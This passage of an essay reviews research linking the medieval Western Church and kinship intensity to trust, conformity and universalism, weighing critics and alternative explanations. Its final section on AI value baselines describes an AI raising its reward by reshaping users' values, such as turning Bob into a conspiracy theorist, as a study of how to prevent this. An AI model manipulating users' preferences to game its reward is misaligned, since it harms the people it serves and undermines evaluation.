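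Within Europe, the measure uses bishoprics, the Church's local administrative centres. Schulz and colleagues divide the map into small cells, about 14 km by 7 km near Stockholm. They count the half-centuries from 550 to 1500 in which each cell had a bishopric within 100 km (two to three days' travel). A region's score is the average of its cells. If half of a region had a bishopric nearby from 800 and the other half from 1200, the region scores 500 years.

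### An index of kinship

The Kinship Intensity Index comes from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database that turns written descriptions of 1,291 societies into codes. On average, the descriptions date from about 1900. Schulz and colleagues put codes for five customs on a common scale and average them:

- a preference for marrying cousins
- men having several wives
- several generations of married couples living together
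- tracing descent through only one side of the family
- clans living in their own neighbourhoods, or people marrying within the community

The codes are crude. They mostly record a society's rules, which may differ from what people did, and an observer in 1900 was writing four centuries after the period of Church exposure being tested. The index is also an average, which can hide differences between societies. The Avar-period communities near Vienna had male-line descent but avoided marrying relatives, so they would score high on the first custom and low on the second. A people with the opposite combination could get the same index score.

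The *Atlas* also covers only a fraction of the world's peoples. To score 7,651 language groups, Schulz and colleagues linked them to the *Atlas* through family trees of languages, so most groups take their score from linguistic relatives. They then averaged the groups in each country, weighted by population. Countries with related languages therefore have similar scores partly because of how the index is built, which is relevant to critics' question of whether such countries are separate pieces of evidence.

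Schulz and colleagues partly deal with these problems by using a second measure, the rate of cousin marriage in the twentieth century. It records what people did, and much more recently. For regions of Italy, Spain and France, the rates come from requests for the pope's permission to marry a first cousin. These rates would leave out couples who never asked, who may have been more common where the Church was weak.

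### From parking tickets to blood donations

The study uses 24 measures of psychology. Many are survey answers, such as how much people value tradition, but some record behaviour. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, students judge which line is longest after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. In a dice game like the one in Greenland, students report a private roll and earn more for higher numbers, except for a six, which earns nothing. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York had immunity from parking fines, so their unpaid tickets show how they behaved when nobody could make them pay.

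The trust measure is people's trust in foreigners, new acquaintances and followers of other religions minus their trust in family, neighbours and people they know. Like Enke's measure of universalism, it captures the gap between insiders and outsiders, so someone who trusts everybody scores the same as someone who trusts nobody.

| Measure | Countries with data | Correlation with Western Church exposure | Correlation with cousin marriage |
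|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong majority | 16 | −0.51 | 0.61 |
| Claiming a high-paying dice roll | 23 | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Willingness to lie in court for a friend | 43 | −0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trust in outsiders compared with insiders | 77 | 0.57 | −0.51 |
| Unpaid parking tickets per diplomat | 149 | −0.47 | 0.33 |
| Voluntary blood donations per 1,000 people | 169 | 0.55 | −0.57 |
| First contribution in a public goods game | 15 | 0.56 | −0.83 |
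| Importance of behaving properly | 78 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

All but the last result are in the direction the theory predicts. The results based on few countries are shaky, and the Church correlations for the conformity experiment and the public goods game could be due to chance. The data on blood donations and parking tickets cover far more countries and don't rely on what people say about themselves. But donation rates also depend on how well a country organises its blood service, and a country's few diplomats may not be typical of their compatriots.

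### Between countries

Schulz and colleagues next controlled for latitude, ruggedness, distance to waterways and how well the land suits farming. The link with teaching children obedience disappeared. An additional 500 years under the Western Church was associated with about 14 more blood donations per 1,000 people, and with changes of 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations in creativity, tradition, trust in outsiders and attachment to the existing social order. These are standard deviations of country averages, which vary much less than individuals do, so the effect on a person would be smaller than these figures suggest.

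Kinship also matched the prediction. An extra 500 years under the Western Church was associated with a kinship index 1.2 standard deviations lower and a 91% lower rate of cousin marriage. For example, if 20% of marriages in one country were between cousins, a 91% lower rate in another would be less than 2%.

Because the Eastern Church had weaker marriage rules, it helps test whether Christianity in general could be responsible. Exposure to the Eastern Church has no clear link with any of the psychological measures once the study controls for geography. That fits the theory, although there are fewer Orthodox countries to study.

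The results for kinship fit the theory less well. In Passmore and Watts's reanalysis, each century under the Western Church was associated with a kinship index 0.23 standard deviations lower, and each century under the Eastern Church with one 0.19 lower. If clans broke up because of the Western Church's stricter rules, the difference between these two figures should be larger.

Countries also differ in wealth, government and the rule of law, any of which could affect trust. Schulz and colleagues say that comparing countries can't establish cause and effect.

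### Between regions of the same country

Schulz and colleagues compared people within countries, because people in the same country share its laws, government and national history. They used the European Social Survey, which covers 440 regions in 36 countries. More than 200,000 people answered questions about individualism, conformity, whether most people can be trusted and whether most people would treat them fairly.

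People in regions with longer Church exposure were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting, and expected fairer treatment. An extra thousand years of exposure was associated with a difference of 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, this time measured across individuals. For trust, this difference would move an average person to about the 55th percentile.

Schulz and colleagues seem generous in calling these effects large. The measure covers only 950 years, so a thousand-year difference in exposure is slightly more than the gap between a region that always had a bishopric nearby and one that never did. Most regions within the same country differ by much less.

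The effect is small, but it held up in many checks. It hardly changes when Schulz and colleagues control for people's religion, which suggests it doesn't come from what people believe today. They also controlled for education, income, Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, and population density in the year 500. In 40 versions of the analysis, every estimate was in the predicted direction and 34 were statistically significant. The pattern also appeared when they looked only at Europe's formerly socialist countries.

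These controls make Roman rule and present-day wealth less likely explanations, but they do less to rule out markets. Bishops were usually based in towns, so a region that got a bishopric early may also have had more trade throughout the Middle Ages. A measure of population in 500 would not capture trade that grew later. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the Church may have chosen where to expand, or brought other changes with it.

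#### Cousins, cheques and cash

They also compared regional rates of cousin marriage in Italy, Spain, France and Turkey. People in regions with more cousin marriage were less trusting and more conformist. In a commentary published with Henrich's reply to his critics, Fenggang Yang objects that the charts depend heavily on Turkey, which was never under the Western Church and has far more cousin marriage. Yang says the line for trust would be flat without Turkey.

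This objection works well against the charts but less well against the comparisons within countries, which ignore the average gap between Turkey and the other countries. In those comparisons, cousin marriage still went with lower trust, lower expectations of fairness and more conformity, though not in every version of the analysis. It had no reliable link with individualism. Including Turkey does make the Church look more important for kinship, since exposure accounts for 77% of the variation in cousin marriage with Turkey and 41% without it.

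Italian provinces with twice the rate of cousin marriage tended to donate about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. Fewer than 30% of households used cheques in the provinces with the most cousin marriage, compared with more than 60% in provinces with almost none. Families kept about 40% of their financial wealth in cash in the first group and less than 15% in the second.

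The blood donation result holds after controlling for the old borders of the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it doesn't just reflect the familiar contrast between northern and southern Italy. The results for cheques and cash generally hold after controlling for education, income and wealth. But people may also prefer cash because nearby banks are scarce or have a bad record, in which case their preference would reflect the quality of the banks more than their trust in strangers.

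### Children of immigrants

The last comparison controls better for people's surroundings. Schulz and colleagues studied between 13,000 and 15,000 people born in Europe to immigrant mothers, and compared those living in the same country with one another.

Their answers varied with the history of their mothers' countries, which suggests that families passed something down. The table shows the change, in standard deviations, for each extra thousand years of exposure, alongside the regional results.

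| Trait | European regions, Western Church | Children of immigrants, Western Church | Children of immigrants, Eastern Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.35 |
| Conformity | −0.15 | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| Trust in most people | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Expecting fair treatment | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.02 |

For three of the four traits in the table, exposure to the Eastern Church, which had weaker marriage rules, is associated with a larger difference than exposure to the Western Church. The margins of error are wide, so this doesn't show that the Eastern Church had more influence. But it is a problem for the theory, because it makes it harder to attribute the results to rules specific to the West.

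The evidence for kinship is better. Children of immigrants from countries with more intensive kinship were less individualistic, less trusting and more conformist. The estimates were about the same size, but less precise, among people whose mothers came from countries with less than 120 years under the Western Church's rules. So the link between kinship and these traits doesn't seem to depend on Europe's history.

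In the strictest version, Schulz and colleagues compared families from different ethnic groups in the same country of origin, using the language they spoke at home to identify the group. Differences in wealth and government between the countries families left, or between those they moved to, therefore can't explain the results. About 3,000 people remained in the analysis. The links with individualism and conformity held, but those with trust and fairness were weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

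Even this evidence leaves other explanations possible. Ethnic groups differ in more than kinship, and people who emigrate may differ from those who stay. Parents also pass on genes as well as habits. Schulz and colleagues don't rule out a genetic contribution, but they think culture is central because the psychological differences follow fairly recent history and appear even between regions of one country.

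It is also unclear whether these families are passing on values or expectations. The questions about trust and fairness concern what other people are like. A mother who grew up where strangers often cheated may teach her children to be careful, but the children may still treat strangers well. The questions about individualism and conformity come closer to measuring what people value.

### Did kinship spread outwards from the first farmers?

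Schulz and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers could use it to test other explanations. Le Bris and Gay (2023), in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, test Emmanuel Todd's theory that Europe never had intensive kinship. Todd thinks that small nuclear families came first, as among many hunter-gatherers. People then invented more complex families, in which first the eldest son stayed with his parents, then all the married sons did, and finally sons were expected to marry relatives. These inventions spread from a few centres that had also invented farming. In his view, Western Europe kept the older form because it was far from these centres, and the Church merely wrote existing custom into law.

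Le Bris and Gay measure this by distance. For places in Europe and Asia, they average each place's distances to Baghdad and Xi'an. As with Church exposure, they adjust for migration. Venezuela's score, for example, depends partly on Spain's because 53% of Venezuelans' ancestry is Spanish.

When an analysis of countries includes both distance and Church exposure, only distance predicts kinship. The same is true across 68 regions of France, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Within each country, le Bris and Gay find that an extra 1,000 km of distance is associated with a rate of cousin marriage about 37% lower, while Church exposure makes no clear difference.

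However, the same calculation shows that regions once in Charlemagne's empire had about 39% less cousin marriage than other regions. Schulz and colleagues use membership in that empire as another measure of the Church's influence, because Frankish kings helped enforce the Church's marriage rules. So le Bris and Gay's own figures are consistent with the rules having reduced cousin marriage where kings enforced them, even if living near a bishop made no difference.

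The results for psychology are mixed. Across countries, Church exposure significantly predicted six out of ten measures, and distance predicted four. Church exposure was a much better predictor among people in European regions, but distance better predicted conformity, trust and fairness among the children of immigrants. Le Bris and Gay conclude that distance explains kinship around the world, while the Church may have had an additional effect on psychology in Europe, perhaps by reinforcing existing traits.

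Their theory has problems too. In Europe, distance from Baghdad and Xi'an mostly measures how far north-west a place is, and many things besides family customs change in that direction. When le Bris and Gay add the date when farming began in each country, that date usually predicts kinship and distance no longer does, although the date doesn't predict psychology. In a reply to other critics, Henrich cites ancient DNA studies that found male-line descent and polygyny among some pre-Christian farmers in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that families there had always been nuclear.

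### Did the Church change families or follow them?

Passmore and Watts raise a related problem with the definition of Church exposure. A country's exposure counts only from when it has a Christian ruler who has adopted the Church's marriage policies. A king whose nobles depended on marrying their cousins might accept baptism but refuse the marriage rules, and his kingdom would then count as unexposed. Rulers of people with looser kinship had less reason to refuse. Loose kinship would then lead to long exposure, producing the same correlation as if the Church had loosened kinship.

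Henrich replies that Passmore and Watts chose his weakest evidence, which he had told readers not to rely on, and ignored the comparisons between regions and between children of immigrants. He has a point about the regions, because that measure counts bishoprics whether or not anyone adopted the marriage rules. But bishops too may have settled first where people were easier to convert. The comparison of immigrants' children shows that something persists in families, but it is little evidence of whether the Church or the loose kinship came first.

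Henrich also says his critics misread his theory as running in only one direction, when he is trying to explain how a self-reinforcing process started. That clarification is fair, but Passmore and Watts are questioning his account of how the process started.

To show that the Church had marriage customs to change, Henrich re-estimated cousin marriage from the Roman epitaphs that Shaw and Saller had studied. He counted couples who shared a family name, then excluded 90% of those with very common names and 10% of the rest. He multiplied the result by four to account for the kinds of first cousin who would not share a name. His estimates were 29% in northern Italy, 25% in Spain and 72% in Noricum, roughly modern Austria.

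These figures are hard to believe. The discounts are Henrich's assumptions. Because he multiplies by four, each unrelated pair he wrongly counts as cousins in a sample of 100 couples adds four percentage points to the estimate. If 20 of those couples shared a name only because the same owner had freed both partners, and none were cousins, the method would still put the rate of cousin marriage at 72% after a 10% discount.

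But Henrich has a good reason to question Shaw and Saller's low estimate. As Passmore and Watts also note, marriage between the children of two brothers or two sisters is rare worldwide, so finding little of it in Rome doesn't show much. The epitaphs are too weak as evidence to support either side.

### Countries that are not independent

Galton's problem affects this study too. Spain, Mexico and Chile all have long Church exposure and fairly loose kinship, but they also share a language and many ancestors.

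Passmore and Watts tried to correct for this with a family tree of the world's languages, which a computer program built by comparing 40 basic words. They matched each of 148 countries to its most widely spoken language and allowed countries with related languages to resemble each other for that reason alone. The estimated effect on kinship of a century under the Western Church fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.06, or from 1.15 to 0.3 over 500 years. The smaller effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

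Henrich makes two replies. First, he says the original study had already dealt with the problem by comparing countries on the same continent and by using Conley standard errors, which adjust the margin of error when nearby or culturally similar countries have similar results.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give reason to doubt that this was enough. They simulated data for 236 nations in which two traits had no effect on each other but neighbouring nations were similar. A reliable method should report a false link about 5% of the time. When neighbours were very similar, ordinary analysis reported one up to 77% of the time. Conley's method never reduced the rate below 40%, and comparing within continents reduced it to 35%. Neither helped much when the similarity came from shared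 ancestry, but a method based on language trees removed almost all the false links.

Henrich's other reply is stronger. He argues that controlling for a language tree removes part of the real effect, because languages and the Church often spread together. The Roman Empire and later the Church spread Latin, which became French, Spanish and Italian. England carried its language and marriage customs into Wales, Scotland and Ireland. If the Church loosened kinship in all these places, attributing their similarity to shared language understates the Church's effect.

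The simulations don't settle this. When Claessens and colleagues built a large real effect into their simulated data, the language method usually found it, but they did not simulate a cause that spreads along with a language. The true effect on kinship could therefore lie anywhere between Passmore and Watts's two estimates. A theory in which the Church transformed the European family would be right only if the true effect were closer to the larger one.

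The regional comparison is better protected, because it is made only within countries, where most people usually speak the same language. But neighbouring regions aren't independent either. Two regions 50 km apart may get their exposure from the same bishopric. The study's main regional estimates treat them as separate cases, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the published margins of error.

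### Communism and Islam as rival explanations

Daniel Seligson, a physicist, tested a simpler alternative in a review of Henrich's book for Persuasion. Using data that Schulz supplied, he found that the kinship index accounted for 18% of the variation between countries in trust of outsiders compared with insiders. Whether a country had been communist or had a Muslim majority accounted for 33%. Seligson calculated that this explanation was 100 times more likely than kinship and declared the book's thesis false.

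The comparison is useful because almost a third of the countries had once been communist, and informers and secret police could plausibly have taught people to be wary. But it doesn't justify such a strong conclusion, because Seligson tested only one of the 24 measures, and one predictor can fit better than another without making the other irrelevant. He also reports that kinship explains the quality of government far less well than the best alternative, but he doesn't name that alternative.

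A Muslim majority is also a poor alternative to kinship as an explanation, because the two overlap. Schulz and colleagues point out that Islamic inheritance customs encouraged men to marry their father's brother's daughter. If cousin marriage makes people wary of outsiders, people in Muslim-majority countries should be warier, and this would appear in Seligson's calculation as an effect of Islam.

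The children of immigrants provide a better test. Among them, the links between kinship and psychology held after Schulz and colleagues controlled for each person's religion. Comparing ethnic groups from the same country of origin also rules out that country's communist past as an explanation, since both groups lived through it. In that comparison, people from groups with more intensive kinship were still clearly more conformist and less individualistic. The evidence that they were less trusting was weaker, and Seligson's objection is about trust.

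## Tight kinship and moral rules beyond the Church

Henrich's theory combines a claim about medieval Europe with a broader claim that family systems everywhere shape people's morality. The broader claim could be true even if the Church's marriage rules had very little effect, because kinship has tightened and loosened in many places for other reasons. Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and colleagues (2022) give several examples in *Kin-based institutions and economic development*. In China, lineage organisations gradually spread after the year 1000 in counties that suited paddy rice or were prone to typhoons. In Africa, fewer peoples traced descent through the mother as cattle herding spread. In India, laws that let women inherit equally led to more arranged marriages between cousins, perhaps because families wanted to keep their land.

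Religion has shaped kinship outside Europe too. In *What explains intensive kinship*, Angeles and Elizalde (2026) find that Islam's effect on kinship is about as large as Christianity's, but in the opposite direction. They also find that only states with highly developed institutions loosened kinship.

Researchers can therefore test the broader claim in places the medieval Western Church never reached. In a partial test, Schulz and colleagues found that kinship predicted the attitudes of immigrants' children even when the family came from a country with almost no Church exposure.

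### Shame, guilt and revenge

In a 2019 study, Enke asked whether societies with tight kinship and those with loose kinship use different moral rules to make people cooperate. He scored pre-industrial societies using the *Ethnographic Atlas*. A society scored higher if people lived in extended families, belonged to clans and traced descent through only one parent's line. Enke compared this score, which resembles the Kinship Intensity Index, with historical and present-day data on morality.

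| | Tight kinship | Loose kinship |
|---|---|---|
| Moral values | Loyalty to the family and community | The same rules for everyone |
| Emotion that discourages cheating | Shame in front of others | Guilt, even if nobody else knows |
| Punishment | Revenge | Punishment by people who were not harmed themselves |
| Other features | Notions of purity and disgust | Belief in gods who care about morality, which seems to have risen and later declined |

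The theory is that each set of rules suits its setting. People who live and work among relatives will probably hear about a theft, and the thief can't easily move away, so shame is a strong deterrent. The threat of revenge protects the group from outsiders. The Marri Baluch, who have very intensive kinship and live by herding and farming in Pakistan, depend on their lineage's reputation for revenge to keep others from stealing their animals. A Marri man who acts like a coward damages his father's and brothers' honour as well as his own.

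Shame and family revenge work less well among strangers, who may never meet again. Cooperation between strangers depends more on traders who would feel guilty about cheating and on bystanders who will take the trouble to punish cheats.

The economist Guido Tabellini built a model of how parents come to teach one kind of morality or the other. People in the model live around a circle and meet in pairs, and each can gain by cheating. Parents decide how much effort to put into teaching their children to cooperate with people who live far away. As Enke explains, their decision depends on how often the child will deal with such people and whether those people will cooperate.

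Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child who deals honestly with distant partners gains 2 from each honest partner and loses 1 to each cheat, compared with avoiding them. If one distant partner in five is honest, the child loses 0.4 per deal on average, so parents have good reason to teach caution. If courts raise the honest share to four in five, the child gains 1.4 per deal on average. That change matters much less to a child who will make a tenth of their deals with distant partners than to one who will make half.

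Values in this model can also be self-sustaining. Children who learn to cooperate only with people nearby grow up to cheat people further away, which gives the next generation of parents the same reason to teach caution.

Enke doesn't present either morality as better. He gives the example of a German volunteer who had run a soup kitchen for 12 years. In 2018, when many Syrian refugees needed food and the kitchen was short of money, he announced that it would put Germans first. The volunteer was clearly not selfish, and the national argument that followed was about whom he owed help to.

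Saying that a custom sustains cooperation doesn't justify it. Revenge may deter theft but still lead to blood feuds, which Bowles used as an example of a harmful norm. Researchers can also easily think of a use for almost any custom after finding it, so the theory's strength depends on how well it predicts which customs go together.

The evidence on how societies with tight kinship punish cheating is less tidy than the table. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto points out that Pashtun tribes and Chinese clans both have strong kinship through the male line, but the Pashtun moral code demands violent revenge for dishonesty, while Chinese clans relied on shutting cheats out of future dealings. In Otto's model, a morality limited to one's own group encourages people to rely on reputation, while revenge depends more on beliefs about honour and on how much people care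 about the future. Data from 128 pre-industrial societies and 272 present-day regions mostly fit these predictions. If Otto is right, tight kinship may explain whom people feel obliged to treat well, but we need to know more about a society to predict how it punishes cheats.

### Night lights on both sides of a border

Enke's study compares whole societies, which also differ in climate, government and history. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by comparing neighbouring peoples in the same country. They estimated economic prosperity roughly from satellite images of lights at night, adjusting for population density.

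One of the 572 pairs is the Ndebele and the Venda in Zimbabwe, who score −0.16 and 1.95 respectively on the Kinship Intensity Index. If tight kinship reduces prosperity, the lights at night should be dimmer on the Venda side of the border between them, even though rainfall, soil and distance to the capital barely change across it.

On average, land within 200 km of such a border had about 7% less light for each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity. By this estimate, the Venda side of the border between the Ndebele and the Venda would have about 14% less light. The estimate rose to about 11% per standard deviation when Bahrami-Rad and colleagues left out the 50 km nearest the border, where light spills across and the two peoples are more likely to live together. Temperature, ruggedness and their other geographic measures showed no clear jump at the borders.

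In one check, however, they kept only the pairs that differed by at least one standard deviation in kinship. The effect fell to about 4% per standard deviation, and the evidence for it became weak. These pairs differ most in kinship, so they ought to provide some of the clearest evidence.

Because the *Atlas* may record what people said they did rather than what they actually did, the team also estimated how closely related people's parents were from the DNA of living people, the same kind of evidence Blöcher and colleagues used at Altheim. Within a country, a people in which everyone's parents were second cousins would have about 28% less light than one in which everyone's parents were unrelated. This result held when the team required at least eight DNA samples per language, but not when they required ten or fifteen.

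The border comparison helps separate the broader claim from the one about the Church, because its results were similar, though less precise, when Bahrami-Rad and colleagues left out Europe, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand. But language, religion and how governments have treated each people can also change sharply at an ethnic border. Night-time lights also don't directly measure morality, since a rich clan could still treat outsiders badly.

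### American bans on cousin marriage

According to Duke University's *Arkadev Ghosh Looks at the Economic Benefits of Interpersonal Relations*, 32 American states banned cousin marriage, starting in 1858. In *Economic Consequences of Kinship*, Ghosh, Hwang and Squires (2023) studied what happened afterwards to families in which such marriages had been common.

Marriage records rarely say that the couple were cousins, so the researchers used surnames to estimate how many were. Suppose 1% of people in an area are called Harlow. If 1,000 Harlows marry and choose partners without regard to kinship, about 10 will marry another Harlow. If 30 do, the extra 20 are probably marriages between relatives. Many cousins have different surnames, so the true number of marriages between relatives might be about four times as high, or 80.

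Henrich had to guess how many Roman couples shared a name by chance, but Ghosh and colleagues had millions of marriage records and could make a much better estimate. The method can still go wrong if people with the same surname live near each other, since they are then more likely to marry even if they aren't closely related.

The researchers linked these surname rates to census data from 1850 to 1940, according to The Ubyssey's *Marrying your cousin*. Married cousins were more likely to live in the countryside and had lower-paying jobs. That alone doesn't show that marrying a cousin made anyone poorer, because isolated farmers may have had few other people to marry.

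The bans provide better evidence. After a ban, people from families with high rates of cousin marriage moved from farms to towns, and gradually into higher-paying work. They also spread across more places and occupations. Any urbanisation that would have happened without a ban would also have affected families who seldom married cousins.

Better health could explain some of the higher pay, since The Ubyssey reports that Hwang and Squires later found significant health effects on the children of cousins. But Ghosh and colleagues think the main cause was more dispersed family ties. Their explanation fits the wider range of places and jobs, which better health wouldn't obviously produce.

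More people from these families also ended up in institutions for the old, sick or destitute, which suggests that relatives were supporting them less.

These results are only indirect evidence about values. Someone who moves to Cleveland and becomes a clerk may have come to trust strangers more, or may just need a job. Most of the people studied also had no clans already, so the study is a good test of the effect of cousin marriage alone, but weaker evidence of what happens when a society loses clans, polygyny and shared households together.

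### Sharing $1,000 in sixty countries

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured values more directly in *Universalism*, using a survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable amount in their own currency, and had to split all of it between two equally well-off people. One was a random stranger from their country. The other was a relative, friend, neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic group. In a further question, people chose between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world.

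On average, people gave 37% to the more distant person. Country averages ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. When interviewers asked what would be morally right, people gave almost the same answers. So most of those who favoured a friend over a stranger apparently thought it was right, rather than giving in to temptation.

The money was hypothetical, but people who shared it more equally were somewhat more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month. Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents, many of whom had given everything to the stranger, because these respondents seemed to have meant the opposite. Most of the paper's results are very similar without this correction.

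The table shows how strongly a country's average universalism was correlated with some of its other features.

| Feature of the country | Simple correlation | Correlation after controlling for income |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among people's ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Rate of cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Ancestors' reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |

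The link between ancestral kinship and universalism is in the predicted direction, but the simple correlation could be due to chance. The link becomes clear only when the researchers compare countries with similar incomes. But if tight kinship makes countries poorer, as Bahrami-Rad and colleagues think, controlling for income removes part of its effect. The larger, income-adjusted figure would then reflect only the effect of kinship through routes other than income, and the simple correlation would be closer to its overall association with universalism.

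The table includes irrigation because it requires neighbours to work together, which could also favour loyalty to one's own group. The correlation with Christianity is the strongest of the four. This could be because Christianity loosened kinship, or because of its teachings or something else about Christian countries, so the survey can't fully separate the broader claim from the claim about religion.

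Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist. At least by this measure, that goes against Henrich's picture of WEIRD societies as unusually fair to outsiders. In rich Western countries, people in big cities were more universalist than people elsewhere, but in low- and middle-income countries they were less universalist, even though they presumably depend more on markets than farmers do.

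Country of residence accounted for only 8.4% of the variation in universalism, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. Even going by the larger correlation, ancestral kinship would account for less than a fifth of that 8.4%, or roughly 1.5% of the differences between individuals. Some of the variation within countries is probably measurement error, since people answered only a few questions by telephone. But country averages differed by at most 20 percentage points, so there must be many Chinese universalists and Ethiopian particularists.

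### Do markets loosen kinship, or does loose kinship create markets?

Tight kinship can make it harder to trade with outsiders. The Marri Baluch told an anthropologist that they avoided trading in towns where they had no lifelong "trading friends" and were reluctant to hire herders who weren't relatives. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues add that a craftsman in such a society could lose every customer from another clan because a cousin got into a fight. Across 91 pre-industrial societies, they found that those scoring one standard deviation higher on a kinship index were 9 percentage points less likely to produce mainly for exchange.

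But in a larger group of 162 societies, kinship was not linked to how much food communities traded with one another, probably because people with intensive kinship can still trade through partners they have known for years, as the Arsi herders far from markets do. Clans may even help trade where courts are weak. Zhang, Deng and Liu (2026) found that clan culture had a stronger effect on exports in regions with weaker formal institutions, and concluded that clans can substitute for them.

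There is also evidence that markets loosen social ties. Enke describes a study of Indian villages with and without access to formal credit, in which Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that ties between villagers weakened where banks arrived. People may keep up some relationships partly because they might need a loan, and a bank makes those relationships less necessary.

Governments may have caused some of the changes that seem to come from markets. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues cite a Turkish reform that added three years of compulsory schooling, after which women wanted more independence and became less likely to marry cousins. In Ghana and Indonesia, new pensions made couples less likely to follow the custom of living with the husband's or wife's family. A pension can replace a son's support even if trade in the village doesn't increase.

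Development doesn't always loosen kinship ties. In Matlab, Bangladesh, cousin marriage seems to have held steady or increased despite more trade, education and city life. As families accepted love marriages, more women chose to marry their cousins. Cousin marriage has also been stable or rising in parts of Pakistan, Iran, Oman and Yemen.

If markets and kinship affect each other, a simple correlation can't show how strong each effect is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 10-point fall in kinship intensity raises trade by 5 points, and every 10-point rise in trade lowers kinship intensity by 4. A law that initially lowers kinship intensity by 10 points would eventually lower it by 12.5 and raise trade by 6.25, because each change reinforces the other. A railway that initially raises trade by 10 points would eventually raise it by 12.5 and lower kinship intensity by 5. In both cases,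 a researcher with only the final figures would see looser kinship alongside more trade. To measure the two effects separately, the researcher would need to know whether the outside event first changed kinship or trade.

The descriptions behind the Kinship Intensity Index date from around 1900 on average, while the night-light data are from 2010. Recent growth therefore can't have caused the earlier kinship, but older prosperity could have caused both. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues partly address this by comparing countries that had the same income in 1950. Those with a kinship index one standard deviation higher were more than 20% poorer in 2018.

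The United States offers better evidence, because researchers have studied both a change in kinship and a change in markets there. After the marriage bans changed kinship, people moved and changed jobs. People also came to rely less on their relatives after the railways that Posch and Raz studied changed markets. Together, these studies make it likely that kinship and markets influence each other, at least in a country where kinship was already fairly loose.

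The railways were spreading while states were passing the bans, and the two changes may have reinforced each other, since a ban may have mattered more to a family that could take a train to a city. Comparing the effects of bans in counties with good and poor market access would test this. To learn whether the same is true of clans, researchers would need to follow places with intensive kinship and measure how people treated strangers before and after a change in marriage or inheritance law, and before and after a road or a bank arrived.

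## Can values recorded before AI count as uninfluenced?

People can accept that markets, families and perhaps the Church shaped human values and still argue for a pre-AI baseline, because their argument concerns the influence of AI systems. A system scored on user satisfaction can raise its score by serving users better or by turning them into people who are easier to satisfy. To tell the difference, someone has to judge the system by values it didn't produce, such as those from before it existed.

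One version of the proposal uses a record of people's values, such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their social, political and moral values. Its 2017–2022 wave mostly came before chatbots were in wide use. Researchers already compare the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, with those in this wave. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether telling four leading models which country a question is about brings their answers closer to those of people there.

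The other version uses the path people's values would have taken if the AI had never existed. This leaves room for people to change their minds for other reasons.

### The formal version

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the path version mathematically, building on two papers from 2022. Most models of an AI agent use a single reward function, a rule that scores everything the agent does. In this paper's model, each state of mind a person could be in, written θ, has its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another, which changes the reward function.

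In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him produces a positive total from the third turn, when it reaches 100. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive.

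To define influence, Carroll and colleagues imagine an "inaction policy", under which the AI always does nothing. They call the course that a person's values would then take the "natural reward evolution". The AI influences someone if the likely course of their values is any different with it than without it. Designers can then score the AI at each moment by the values the person would probably have had at that moment without it:

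score at time *t* = sum over every θ of (chance of θ at time *t* without the AI) × (score θ gives the AI's action)

Suppose Bob has friends who like conspiracy theories, and there is a 30% chance (an invented figure, like the 60% below) that they would have converted him by now. Showing him a conspiracy theory then scores 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 100, which is −40. If doing nothing scores zero, the AI should leave him alone. But if the chance is 60%, the same action scores 20, and the AI should go ahead. The AI no longer gets credit for its own influence on Bob, only for going along with his friends' influence. The influence of a market or a church would count in the same way.

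Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to judge an AI when people's values can change. Four of them use some kind of baseline.

| How to judge the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| By the values people start with | Can hold people to values they would have outgrown |
| By the values they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those values, and can still push them into things they will hate |
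| By their values at each moment, provided the AI doesn't change the path those values take | May leave the AI little to do |
| By every set of values they could end up with, all of which must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

An AI can still do harm if it judges its actions by the values a person would have had without it. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate the life if he had it. Without the AI he would go on dreaming, so the AI would push him into poetry and keep him there.

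A strict ban on influence would also rule out some beneficial influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If those beliefs affect how people judge what an AI does, changing them counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, just as converting Bob does.

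Carroll and colleagues mostly discuss one AI system and one person, though they think their model could be adapted to a whole society. They accept that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means in practice. A company could withhold a single assistant from a random group of users and see how their values develop, but nobody can take AI away from a society that already depends on it and observe the values its people would otherwise have had. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) makes the same point about deployed models in general. It recommends comparing them with what organisations currently do and treats the choice of baseline as a political question.

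### When conditions change and the record doesn't

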